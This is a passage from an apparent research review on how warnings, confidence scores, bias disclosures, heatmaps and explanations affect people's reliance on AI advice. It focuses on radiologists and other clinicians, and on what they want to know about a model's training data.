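Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told users how often an AI erred on the kinds of case it handled badly. They recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person classified 30 hotel reviews (as genuine or fake), satellite images or photographs of birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and others also saw a short warning, such as "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time", on items of a kind the AI handled badly.

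The researchers made up the AI's answers to control its accuracy. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 items in one weak group and 1 of 5 in another. The researchers told participants who saw its answers that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of the 30 items.

| Task | Weak groups | Overall accuracy with AI and warnings, compared with no AI | Effect of warnings on the weak groups |
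|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | Higher (95% confidence interval 6 to 22 points) | No significant effect |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant effect |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Higher (0 to 16 points) | Better on woodpeckers than with AI alone; no significant effect on wrens |

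Overall accuracy was not significantly higher with the warnings than with the AI alone in any of the tasks. The main evidence for the warnings is therefore that they prevented a loss of accuracy on woodpeckers, where participants who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse than participants who had no AI. A label for radiologists would need to do the same, helping them find the cancers that they would detect without a program but miss when it does not flag them.

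The hotel reviews show that a true and specific warning can fail. A review was either genuine or fake, so if the AI was right on 20% of a group, the opposite answer was right on 80%. On the ten reviews from groups where the AI was weak, always accepting its answer would have scored three, and always reversing it would have scored seven. Yet the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on these reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. People without AI judged only about 56% of reviews correctly, so rereading a review would not have helped much. With the woodpeckers, the warning named the likely confusion, and participants could look at the bird again. Radiologists can also look at an X-ray again, but this may not help much when a tumour is faint.

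Cabrera and colleagues report that participants relied on the AI more for the 20 ordinary items, which carried no warnings, when they saw warnings on other items. They suggest that an AI seems more dependable elsewhere when its errors are confined to a few known groups. The evidence is weak, since the difference from showing the AI without warnings was not significant for the birds. The effect would resemble what happened with the camouflaged soldiers, except that the extra reliance was justified here because the AI was right on 95% of the ordinary items.

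The warnings did not significantly change participants' ratings of trust in the AI, even for the birds, where they changed participants' answers. This is the reverse of the myeloma experiment, and it means a trust questionnaire could also fail to detect a label that works.

Participants also seem to have needed practice with the warnings. On the hotel reviews, those who saw warnings began about as accurate as those with the AI alone, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points per review, or 18 points over the session. A study that showed radiologists a label for only a few cases might underestimate the label's effect.

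### Confidence in a single prediction

An AI can also report its confidence in each prediction, meaning the probability that the prediction is correct, rather than give the same warning for every member of a group. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers made 20 practice predictions and then 40 that counted, with a small bonus for each correct answer and a penalty for each wrong one. Each time, they answered first and then chose whether to keep their own answer or use the model's. Half saw a statement that the model was correct a certain number of times out of ten "on individuals similar to this one".

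Without this statement, participants chose the model's answer about equally often whatever the model's confidence. With the statement, they chose the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80% and somewhat less often when it was below 60%. Their reliance therefore became more appropriate, in that it followed the probability of a correct answer, but their final answers were no more accurate.

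Zhang and colleagues think this was because people and the model found the same cases difficult. The model was right on 75% of cases and participants alone on 65%, and participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. If, for example, the model is right on 55% of its least certain cases and a person on 52%, the person is correct to doubt the model on these cases but would still do slightly worse by overriding it. When the model was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so extra trust changed few answers.

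In a second experiment, nine people saw how much each attribute, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the model's prediction. Seeing these contributions did not make them more likely to distrust uncertain predictions, though the sample was too small to rule out an effect.

More recent studies also suggest that the effect depends on the kind of information shown. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing users the AI's confidence led them to follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Showing them its past performance seems to have led them to rely on it more even when it was wrong. The impressive figures beside the warning in the myeloma experiment may have had a similar effect.

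*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. When participants saw the model's two most likely answers, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time if it was correct and 61% of the time if it was wrong. When they rejected an incorrect suggestion, the answer they chose instead was correct only 28.9% of the time.

Radiologists might benefit more from confidence scores than these participants did, because they can catch some of a model's errors themselves. Taib and colleagues' readers, working alone, found most of the cancers that the program missed. However, the scores come from the same model whose training population is in doubt. Zhang and colleagues checked that their model's confidence matched its accuracy, and they warn that this is not true of all models. If a model reports 90% confidence for young patients but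 is right on only 75% of them, the score will make radiologists more likely to accept its errors. Information about the training population could help by indicating which patients' scores need checking.

Appropriate reliance can rise without people getting better at recognising errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Appropriate reliance was 61.8% when participants saw one overall recommendation, and 66.9% when they also saw separate advice for each type of input and explanations in plain language. Participants who followed every recommendation would have scored 75%, so agreeing with the AI more often could also produce such a rise.

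### A model's bias and the feature behind it

A model can treat a group unfairly without data on who belongs to it, by using a proxy, a feature that is more common in that group. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied whether people correct for such a bias once they know about it. The 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. One version of the model used the applicant's gender, while another used the applicant's university and rated applicants from women's colleges as less likely to repay on time.

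Participants judged ten applicants, then read a disclosure that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men and that this ratio should be at least 80%. They then judged ten more applicants. Some participants in the university version also saw a chart showing which colleges were associated with women. Separately, some participants saw an explanation with every applicant, in the form of a bar chart showing how much each feature had counted for or against that person. The table shows how judgements in the university version changed after the disclosure.

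| Information disclosed | Explanations shown | Participants saw the model as less fair | Participants approved women and men more equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias only | No | No significant change | No significant change |
| Bias and the link with women's colleges | No | Yes | No significant change |
| Bias only | Yes | Yes, on one of two measures | Yes |
| Bias and the link with women's colleges | Yes | Yes | Yes |

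In the study in the second row, participants understood that the model was unfair but did not make fairer decisions, much like the physicians who doubted the myeloma model and still followed it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the participants did not know which individual predictions to overturn.

The disclosures seem to have produced the improvement in the last two rows by undoing unfairness that the explanations had caused. In the first ten cases, participants who saw explanations approved fewer women than those who did not. Participants who had both explanations and disclosures did not approve women and men at significantly more equal rates than participants who had neither. Some of the improvement could also be due to practice, since no group judged the second set of applicants without reading a disclosure.

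Some participants could not remember which colleges were women's colleges. Others knew about the bias and accepted it, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Radiologists could reason similarly about a model that clears young patients more readily, and they would be partly right, because young patients are less often ill.

Imaging models also use proxies, such as a chest drain as a sign of pneumothorax. Radiologists could not learn about this proxy from a label that lists only patients' ages and sexes, even if the list were complete.

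### Warnings before the work begins

Hospitals could teach radiologists about a model's weaknesses beforehand instead of showing them on the screen. In He, Kuiper and Gadiraju's *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), 249 people answered logic questions with advice from an AI. Some first took a tutorial that corrected their mistakes and showed that the AI could be wrong. Participants who had overestimated their own performance relied on the AI more appropriately after the tutorial. Those who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately and gave fewer correct answers, perhaps because they came to think they were better than the AI. Across all participants, the improvement was not statistically significant. A label could likewise help some radiologists and harm others, and the average result would not show either effect.

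He and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chiang and colleagues that is closer to a training-data label. Participants were taught in a brief lesson that a model may perform differently on different data. They then relied less on wrong output for data unlike the model's training data, which suggests that even a general message can reduce errors on such data. Judging whether decisions improved overall would also require knowing how much correct output participants rejected.

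### What "few patients over 80" gives a reader

Warnings that changed decisions tended to describe the failure, apply to a case the user could recognise, and appear when the user was deciding. No experiment varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The table compares statements shown to users with two that a radiologist might see.

| Statement | What it says about errors | How the user knows it applies | When the user sees it |
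|---|---|---|---|
| "The model confuses these two classes 80% of the time" | Which error, and how often | The program shows it only on relevant items | With the item |
| Correct six times out of ten on similar people | How often, but not which error | It refers to the person on the screen | With the prediction |
| Women approved at 65% of the rate for men | Which group the model treats worse | The user must know the applicant's gender | Once, between two sets of cases |
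| Few patients over 80 in training | Nothing | The user must check the patient's age | Depends on the hospital |
| Often misses a pneumothorax if there is no chest drain | Which error | The user can see whether there is a drain | Depends on the hospital |

Radiologists can recognise when the statement about patients over 80 applies, because age is normally in the patient's record. A program could also read the age and show the statement only for those patients, which would solve the problem of timing. But radiologists would still need a measured error rate to know whether to doubt a flag or a "no finding", and by how much.

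Cabrera and colleagues recommend that warnings be actionable, simple and significant. They consider a warning significant if it concerns a common or serious failure, and they advise developers to leave out other warnings because people begin to ignore messages that appear constantly. The statement "Few patients over 80" is simple, but it omits the model's error rate for those patients, which is needed to judge whether the warning is significant.

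### From short tasks to radiology

In these experiments, the researchers often knew where the AI would fail because they had designed the failures. The developer of a medical program can warn only about failures that someone has found. But the developer knows the training population before the program is used on patients, so a label describing that population can point to a possible weakness before anyone has measured it.

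The warnings in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment were also far stronger than most medical warnings could be. They concerned answers that were wrong 60% or 80% of the time, so participants could ignore the AI on those items and lose little. A radiologist would face a much harder decision than participants in the bird task did. In the earlier example of young patients, a "no finding" was wrong only about 10% of the time, so she would have to treat the warning as a reason to look again, then tell the few false results from the many true ones herself.

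An incomplete list of a program's weaknesses could do harm if it made radiologists trust the program more for patients the list doesn't mention. Suppose a program makes 20 errors on 100 patients over 80 and 45 errors on 900 younger patients, and radiologists normally accept 80% of its output, right or wrong. If a label reduced their acceptance of errors in the older group to 50%, they would accept 6 fewer errors. If it also raised their acceptance to 95% for the younger patients, they would accept about 7 more errors there, cancelling the gain. They would also accept about 128 more correct results for younger patients, so the label might still be worthwhile if the extra errors were minor, but perhaps not if they included missed cancers in a group that nobody had thought to list.

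## Clinician experiments with explanations, model information and attitude priming

Experiments have also added information to the AI output shown to clinicians. In several of them, this did little to stop clinicians from following the output when it was wrong. The added information was mainly explanations of single results, such as heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's prediction. None of the experiments described a training population, but one used models that were wrong about whole groups of patients.

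### Models biased against particular patients

For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants reviewed the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which narrows the airways.

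The first two cases came without AI. In the next six, a model gave each of the three diagnoses a score from 0 to 100. The model was standard in three of these cases and biased in the other three. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps. According to The Hospitalist, a ninth case came with the opinion of an imaginary colleague.

The trial's registration, reproduced in trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three biases. Each participant met only one of them:

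- The model always gave a high score for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more.
- The model always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older.
- The model always gave a high score for COPD if the researchers had put the X-ray through a filter.

The scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of prediction they were seeing.

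| | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Changes are measured from a baseline accuracy of 73.0% without AI. With the biased model, accuracy was 2.3 points higher when heatmaps were shown (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heatmaps may have had no effect or may have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy.

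The 11.3-point fall is an average over three diagnoses, only one of which had biased scores. If participants did as well on the other two as they had without AI, their accuracy on the one with biased scores fell by about 34 points.

A heatmap could help participants only if they recognised that the model was using the wrong part of the image. For patients over 80, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Participants who saw colour on the bones had to infer that the pneumonia score was unreliable and then diagnose the patient without it. The researchers think clinicians may need training to use heatmaps and that written descriptions might work better, Healthcare Dive reports.

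All three biases made the model report a disease too often, so the experiment tested false alarms but not missed disease. Heatmaps appeared only with scores above 50, so a heatmap of this kind would not appear for the 19-year-old woman whose X-ray the AI has labelled "no finding".

No group in the experiment was warned about the bias, so it is unknown whether a warning would have helped. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so many would not have been looking for a bias. A clinician who doesn't know that AI can be biased in this way may see no reason to read a list of ages and sexes.

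Such a list might not have revealed these biases. A model can learn to over-diagnose pneumonia in older patients even if its training data include many of them, when most of those patients had pneumonia. A label that gave only the number of older patients would then look reassuring. A list of patients' traits would also not include the filter.

### Two mammography experiments with different results

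*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) varied how much information radiologists had for judging an AI's suggestions. Ninety-two radiologists read 15 mammograms online and assigned each breast to a BI-RADS category, making 30 decisions each. They believed the suggestions came from a real AI, but the researchers had written them. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, four too high and four too low, and six of the eight were off by only one category.

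In one part of the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned radiologists to one of three groups:

- The first group could see only the AI's suggestions.
- The second could also open a heatmap, which a senior radiologist had drawn. Green, yellow and red areas stood for no, low and high probability of malignant tissue.
- The third could open the heatmap and a bar chart of six attributes that had supposedly influenced the suggestion. These were the shape, margin and density of the abnormality, the uniformity of the detector, and the patient's age and genetic predisposition.

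The groups did not differ significantly in their errors. Across the whole experiment, radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

The result is weak evidence about the bar charts, because radiologists hardly looked at them. They kept a chart open for more than two seconds in only 9% of the cases where one was available, whereas they opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where it was available. They had to hold the mouse over a small field to see the chart, which closed after ten seconds. Radiologists who opened the charts more often were more accurate, but being careful might explain both.

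A training-data label in a similar place could also go unread. If radiologists read the label in 9% of cases, and reading it halved the errors they accepted in those cases, it would prevent fewer than 5 in every 100 of the errors they would otherwise accept. But the label doesn't change from patient to patient, so a radiologist could read it once and remember it.

Heatmaps appeared to work much better in the Milan experiment, where researchers secretly altered 30% of an AI's suggestions. The six radiologists had a further session with heatmaps alongside the suggestions. When they saw the AI's suggestion before answering, they followed 17.8% of the altered suggestions, AuntMinnieEurope reports, down from 36.1% without heatmaps. When they answered first, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 17.2% of readings with an altered suggestion, down from 33.9%. They still benefited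 from the AI on the unaltered cases, where their accuracy was 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% when they read alone.

The two experiments' results may differ partly because of their designs. The Milan team compared the same people with and without heatmaps, which makes an effect easier to detect. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues compared different people, dividing 92 radiologists among seven groups, including four described below. An average group had 13 members and made about 105 decisions on wrong suggestions. Even if these decisions were independent, the difference between two groups would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

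Their measure of error may also have hidden an effect. When they compared radiologists with low and high experience of AI, the average errors were only 0.05 and 0.06 of a category, although 36% of all decisions were wrong. Decisions that were too high must have largely cancelled out those that were too low. If they used the same average to compare the groups, they could not have detected the benefit of a heatmap that reduced both kinds of error equally.

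The Milan result also has a weakness, because the session with heatmaps always came last. By then the radiologists had read the same 200 mammograms twice, and may have become better at reading them or more suspicious of the AI. The chest X-ray experiment in which boxes seemed to reduce missed cancers had the same problem.

How the Milan team produced the wrong suggestions may also matter. A real model generated the suggestions and heatmaps, and the researchers then moved some suggestions by one category. If they left the heatmaps as they were, a radiologist could have seen a bright red area next to a suggestion that the breast was nearly normal, which would have revealed the alteration. When a model makes a real error, its suggestion and heatmap come from the same faulty calculation, as they did in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, so they may agree.

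This can't be the whole explanation, since a human expert drew the heatmaps in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' study, and those heatmaps could also have contradicted the wrong suggestions. But it is a reason to doubt that heatmaps would halve the effect of a working program's own errors.

### General messages about AI

A training-data label describes the model rather than the patient, so it is more like a general message about AI than a heatmap. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested such messages on the other four groups, all of whom could open the heatmaps and charts. Before they began, one group watched a video about the potential of AI in medical diagnosis, another about its pitfalls, and a third about both, while the fourth watched no video. The researchers compiled the videos from statements by experts in medical AI.

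The groups again did not differ significantly in their errors. The researchers suggest that the images, heatmaps and suggestions the radiologists saw influenced them far more than a general attitude towards AI did.

Radiologists sometimes saw a correct suggestion and still chose a lower category, and in 96% of these decisions the radiologist had not seen the positive video. This is weaker evidence that the videos mattered than it may seem, because six of the seven groups had not seen the positive video, so about 86% would be expected if it made no difference.

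A stronger warning might not have helped these radiologists either, because they chose the wrong category 70% of the time when they disagreed with a suggestion.

Information about a particular model might have more effect than a video about AI in general. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians used either an AI system or the Centor score, a checklist doctors already use to estimate the chance of strep throat. Clinicians trusted the AI system less than the checklist, by an estimated 0.41 points, when the system displayed its performance characteristics. When it displayed similar examples instead, the difference in trust was not significant.

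Performance characteristics normally describe a model as a whole, so, like a label, they stay the same for every patient. But the study compared an AI shown with these figures to a familiar checklist, not to the same AI without them, so some of the lost trust may have been distrust of AI.

Explanations more often raise trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a systematic review, includes seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In one of the studies, 70% of physicians in pathology agreed that explanations had increased their trust in an AI that marked areas of an image.

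Some researchers have treated greater use of AI as the expected benefit of explanations. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* set out to test whether radiologists assessing lung nodules on CT scans would trust an AI more, and follow its recommendations more often, if they could see its reasons. More frequent agreement with the AI would not show that radiologists had become better at noticing its errors.

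### Boxes, similar images and medical reasons

The form of an explanation affects how easily a doctor can check it. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues, in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They read each X-ray first without advice, then with advice from a simulated AI that was right in three quarters of the readings. The advice came with either a local explanation (a box around the suspicious area) or a global one (a set of similar images from earlier cases).

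| AI advice | Correct diagnoses with a box | Correct diagnoses with similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians benefited more from boxes than from similar images when the AI's advice was right, but there was no evidence that the type of explanation made a difference when the advice was wrong. At the experiment's rate of AI errors, physicians would be right on about 75.5% of cases with boxes and 70.5% with similar images. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would choose the boxes, but its radiologists would accept about as many AI errors as before.

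Boxes also made physicians decide faster. The researchers measured how quickly physicians agreed or disagreed with the advice, and treated speed as a rough sign that they were relying on it without checking. Boxes increased this "simple trust" even when the advice was wrong. A box saves a reader the effort of searching, but it may also lead her to check only the marked area.

When the advice was correct, physicians with expertise in the task did better with boxes than with similar images if the AI's stated confidence was low (65% to 79%). Less expert physicians again did better with boxes than with similar images, but if the stated confidence was high (80% to 94%). Perhaps the experts could recognise obvious disease without help, while the others needed an exact location. The low-confidence boxes were deliberately drawn less precisely, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the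 stated confidence from that of the box.

Every physician in this experiment saw some kind of explanation. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* did compare advice with and without marks on the X-ray, but all of the advice was accurate, so the study cannot show how the marks would affect physicians when the AI is wrong.

Similar images show what a disease looked like in earlier patients, but they don't show how many patients of each kind were in the training population. A radiologist could see four good examples of pneumonia beside the young woman's X-ray without learning that the training data included few patients of her age.

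Other explanations use the features that doctors look for. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), clinicians examined skin lesions with an AI that gave such reasons and marked where on the lesion they applied. They trusted it more than a conventional AI and were more confident in their diagnoses, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. A later experiment with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found that accuracy was significantly higher with explanations than with AI predictions alone. The size of the improvement was unrelated to the dermatologists' experience. The overall gain could have come from catching more of the AI's errors, accepting more of its correct output, or both.

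An explanation can also reveal some kinds of error but not others. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied radiologists who used AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions, so they could notice an error at a particular spot, but it did not let them evaluate how the AI had combined the lesions into a stage. The radiologists most trusted explanations that resembled clinical reasoning, although these also took more mental effort.

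### Experience and the order of judgement

Fluent written explanations can mislead people who lack the knowledge to check them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which Orson Xu and colleagues asked nearly 800 members of the public and primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from images. The AI gave its prediction alone, with reasons written by a language model, or with images of similar conditions.

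DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that an AI's written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with explanations and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. The explanations also often made them more confident in a wrong answer.

Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. Xu thinks experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence.

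Physicians were no more accurate with the reasons than with the prediction alone. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with reasons and 25.8% without, but the difference was not significant. However, their confidence matched their accuracy better with reasons. This could help patients if unsure doctors ask for a second opinion or another test, which the experiment did not measure.

In other studies, experience protected clinicians less reliably. In Milan, the least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the altered suggestions they saw before answering, and the most experienced followed 30.0%. Heatmaps lowered the least experienced group's rate to 20.0%, but the most experienced radiologists still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases. The study had only two radiologists at each experience level. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found no significant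 difference by experience, although most of their participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week.

The type of advice may partly explain why Xu's physicians resisted errors better. A doctor who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border and disagree. A suggested BI-RADS category doesn't point to a specific feature, so a radiologist who doubts it has to reassess the whole breast. The figures also measure different things. Xu's result is a change in accuracy. In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, physicians were right on only about a quarter of cases with wrong advice, but they would have misread some of those X-rays without it.

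Even the experienced physicians in Xu's experiment deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong when the answer came with written reasons. This supports the advice to read an image before looking at the AI's result. But in the Milan experiment, the order made almost no difference, even with heatmaps.

Looking at an image before seeing the AI's advice may help a reader little if she doesn't commit to an answer. All of Prinster and colleagues' physicians viewed the X-ray before they saw any advice, but they didn't have to record a diagnosis first. A reader with only a vague impression can adopt the AI's answer without noticing that she has changed her mind. Recording an answer makes the disagreement visible, although in Milan radiologists without heatmaps still gave up a correct recorded answer in about a third of the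 readings where the suggestion was wrong.

### A label that is the same for every patient

A training-data label gives a radiologist less to check than any of these explanations. She can compare a box with the area it marks, or a written reason with the lesion, but she can compare a label only with the patient's traits. That comparison has the same result whether the AI is right or wrong about the patient.

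For some biases, a statement about a whole patient group would be enough for clinicians to correct for them. Jabbour and colleagues' biased model gave every patient aged 80 or over a high pneumonia score, whether or not they had pneumonia. Clinicians could therefore ignore the score for all these patients without losing any information about which of them were ill. Their accuracy should then return to about 73%, the level clinicians reached without AI. An experiment could test this by adding a group who read "this model scores pneumonia too high in patients aged 80 or over".

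Underdiagnosis of a group that is scarce in the training data is usually a milder fault. A program that misses 30% of the group's cancers still finds the other 70%, so a radiologist who ignored all its output for that group would lose those correct flags.

A radiologist can see a label before the AI has given any answer, unlike a heatmap or a written reason. She could use the label to decide which patients' images to read before she opens the AI's result, and record her own diagnosis for each. If she did this for every patient under 20, only a small share of her cases would need the extra work. She would already have written down whether she saw a shadow behind the heart, so she would not need the label to show whether the AI's "no finding" was wrong.

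## Interviews, surveys and field studies of clinicians

In interviews, clinicians say they want to know which patients an AI model was trained on. It is much less certain that they would read this information at work. Few studies have observed clinicians using AI, and none seems to have counted how often they open a model card.

### What clinicians ask about training data

Winter and Wilcox (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. They wanted to learn what medical experts ask for when they first meet a diagnostic assistant, because they thought people and AI needed more than accurate predictions to work well together. Cai, Winter and colleagues, in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, describe how writing training materials for an assistant that helps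 grade prostate cancer changed the team's own understanding of what users needed. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, later interviewed 12 health professionals and four students, because researchers still knew little about how to introduce AI to people without a technical background.

*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) has the fullest answers about training data. The participants were eight clinicians, only one of them a radiologist, and eight AI experts, and most were in the Netherlands. They commented on three descriptions of the same model: a model card, a model facts label and a completed TRIPOD-AI checklist, which researchers use when they publish a prediction model.

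Most participants in both groups wanted clinicians to be able to compare their patient with the training population. Clinicians asked for four kinds of information, and the tests of imaging models suggest that some kinds would be more useful than others.

| Information | Why clinicians wanted it | What tests of models suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from | To judge whether the training patients resemble local ones | Limited value: a COVID-19 model did much worse on a second set of patients from the same institution |
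| Number of patients | To estimate how good the model is | Little value alone: models trained on 707,626 X-rays still underdiagnosed some groups more than others |
| Class balance | To see whether one kind of patient dominates | Useful if it covers disease frequency, which explained one pneumonia model's inflated score |
| Who was excluded | To avoid using the model on patients it never learned from | Most useful: tests on patients from the same collection cannot reveal errors in a group that is absent from it |

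Clinicians called the number of patients crucial because they associated a large training set with better performance. One lay participant in Anik and Bunt's study also considered sample size most important.

Class imbalance is an uneven split of training cases between the categories a model must distinguish. Clinicians seem to have understood the term more loosely. One asked whether a model trained only on N1 patients, whose cancer has reached a few lymph nodes, would also work for N2 patients, whose cancer has spread further. The AI experts stressed class imbalance before seeing the checklist, whereas clinicians remarked on it when they read it there, so the example may have prompted some of their interest. The clinicians also found its wording too technical and suggested a table, a graph or an interactive comparison.

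Clinicians wanted performance figures in familiar terms, such as sensitivity, specificity and false positives. One pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 may still be poor if its balance between sensitivity and specificity doesn't suit the clinical question. Another could work out what a figure meant each time but could not tell whether it was good. In the earlier cancer example, that clinician would understand a miss rate of 30% but would not know that the program stops helping once the miss rate reaches about 27%.

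Mingels invited 26 clinicians to be interviewed. Eight took part, and another eight declined for lack of time. The sample probably overstates clinicians' interest, because those who were too busy for an interview may also be too busy to read a label.

### How much detail, and in what form

Participants liked the first page of the model facts label best and the model card least. But the model facts label lacked the number of training patients, the class balance and the exclusions, which clinicians had said they needed. The checklist included all three. One clinician preferred the checklist for background and the shorter label for use in the clinic. Everyone saw the three formats in the same order, which may have affected the ranking.

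Participants suggested putting a summary inside the software and letting users open further detail. This would suit both curious and busy users, but it makes what the summary includes more important. If exclusions appear only in the further detail, a clinician who doesn't suspect a gap has little reason to look for them.

The AI experts and clinicians differed over warnings. Some experts thought it safest for the software to block its use on patients outside the model's scope, or to show a pop-up. Some clinicians said they could judge the scope themselves, and one argued that a person of 72 may function better than their age suggests. Unusual fitness is a good reason not to choose a patient's treatment by age alone, but it does not show how a model will perform on that patient. Other clinicians expected colleagues to tire of pop-ups and either not read disclaimers or forget them.

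The experts also admitted that developers often describe a model's limits too vaguely. They said that people without clinical training struggle to judge which gaps matter, and they wanted clinicians to help write the warnings.

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) found similar tensions in a survey of 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians in Atlanta. Forty-five agreed that understanding an AI's output increases trust, and 45 agreed that overreliance on AI puts patients at risk, so at least 33 agreed with both. These views are compatible if understanding raises trust only when the output is trustworthy, but the survey did not test whether this is so.

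Three quarters of the clinicians in that survey said they would trust AI for a stable patient, but only 44% said so for a critically ill patient in intensive care. More caution makes sense when an error could kill someone, but a clinician who bases trust on the severity of the illness could trust a model too much for stable patients of a kind that was rare in its training data. The model may be less accurate for them than for critically ill patients of a kind that was common in the data. Darla and colleagues asked about hypothetical patients, so clinicians may behave differently with real ones.

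### Clinicians reassured by familiar training data

Information about the training population seems to have made clinicians less worried in one study. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for an online psychiatric clinic in Denmark. The psychologists tried a prototype that used questionnaire answers and personal details to predict which of four treatments a patient needed (for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia). The model's training data came from 1,068 adults referred to the same clinic.

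Kelly and colleagues conclude that concerns about bias were "muted" because the model was trained on data that the psychologists used and saw as representative of their patients. This is the researchers' interpretation, and the closest statement they quote is from a psychologist who would trust the AI as much as the existing system because "it's the same data".

This reassurance was partly justified. Differences in population, questionnaires or referral rules are less likely to make a model fail at the clinic whose patients it learned from. The psychologists could reasonably worry less about such differences than an outside hospital, which would have had to test for them. These could still have changed after the training data ended in December 2022.

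The reassurance about bias was much less justified, because the model had learned to predict the treatments that the clinic's psychologists had chosen. Suppose the psychologists had wrongly sent 30% of older patients with panic disorder for depression treatment. A model that copied all their decisions would repeat this mistake and still score 100% on held-out patients, because their records contain the same mistake. Bernhardt and colleagues raised this objection to tests of underdiagnosis in chest X-rays. Representative data would make the problem harder to notice, because the model's answers would look normal to the people whose decisions it had learned to copy.

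The psychologists also judged the model by whether it agreed with them. One said her trust had grown because it agreed with her, but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". Agreement is weak evidence that a model is right when it has learned from the same team's decisions.

The model also did not have quite "the same data", because it did not receive the free text in which patients describe their problems in their own words. The psychologist who had used that phrase said the team got most of its information from this text, and all five considered its absence a serious limitation. They worried that the model would miss a risk of suicide or a reason to reject an application. A label could correctly state that the training patients were representative without mentioning that the model never saw the most useful part of their records. In radiology, a similar gap would arise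 if a model had no access to earlier images or the patient's symptoms.

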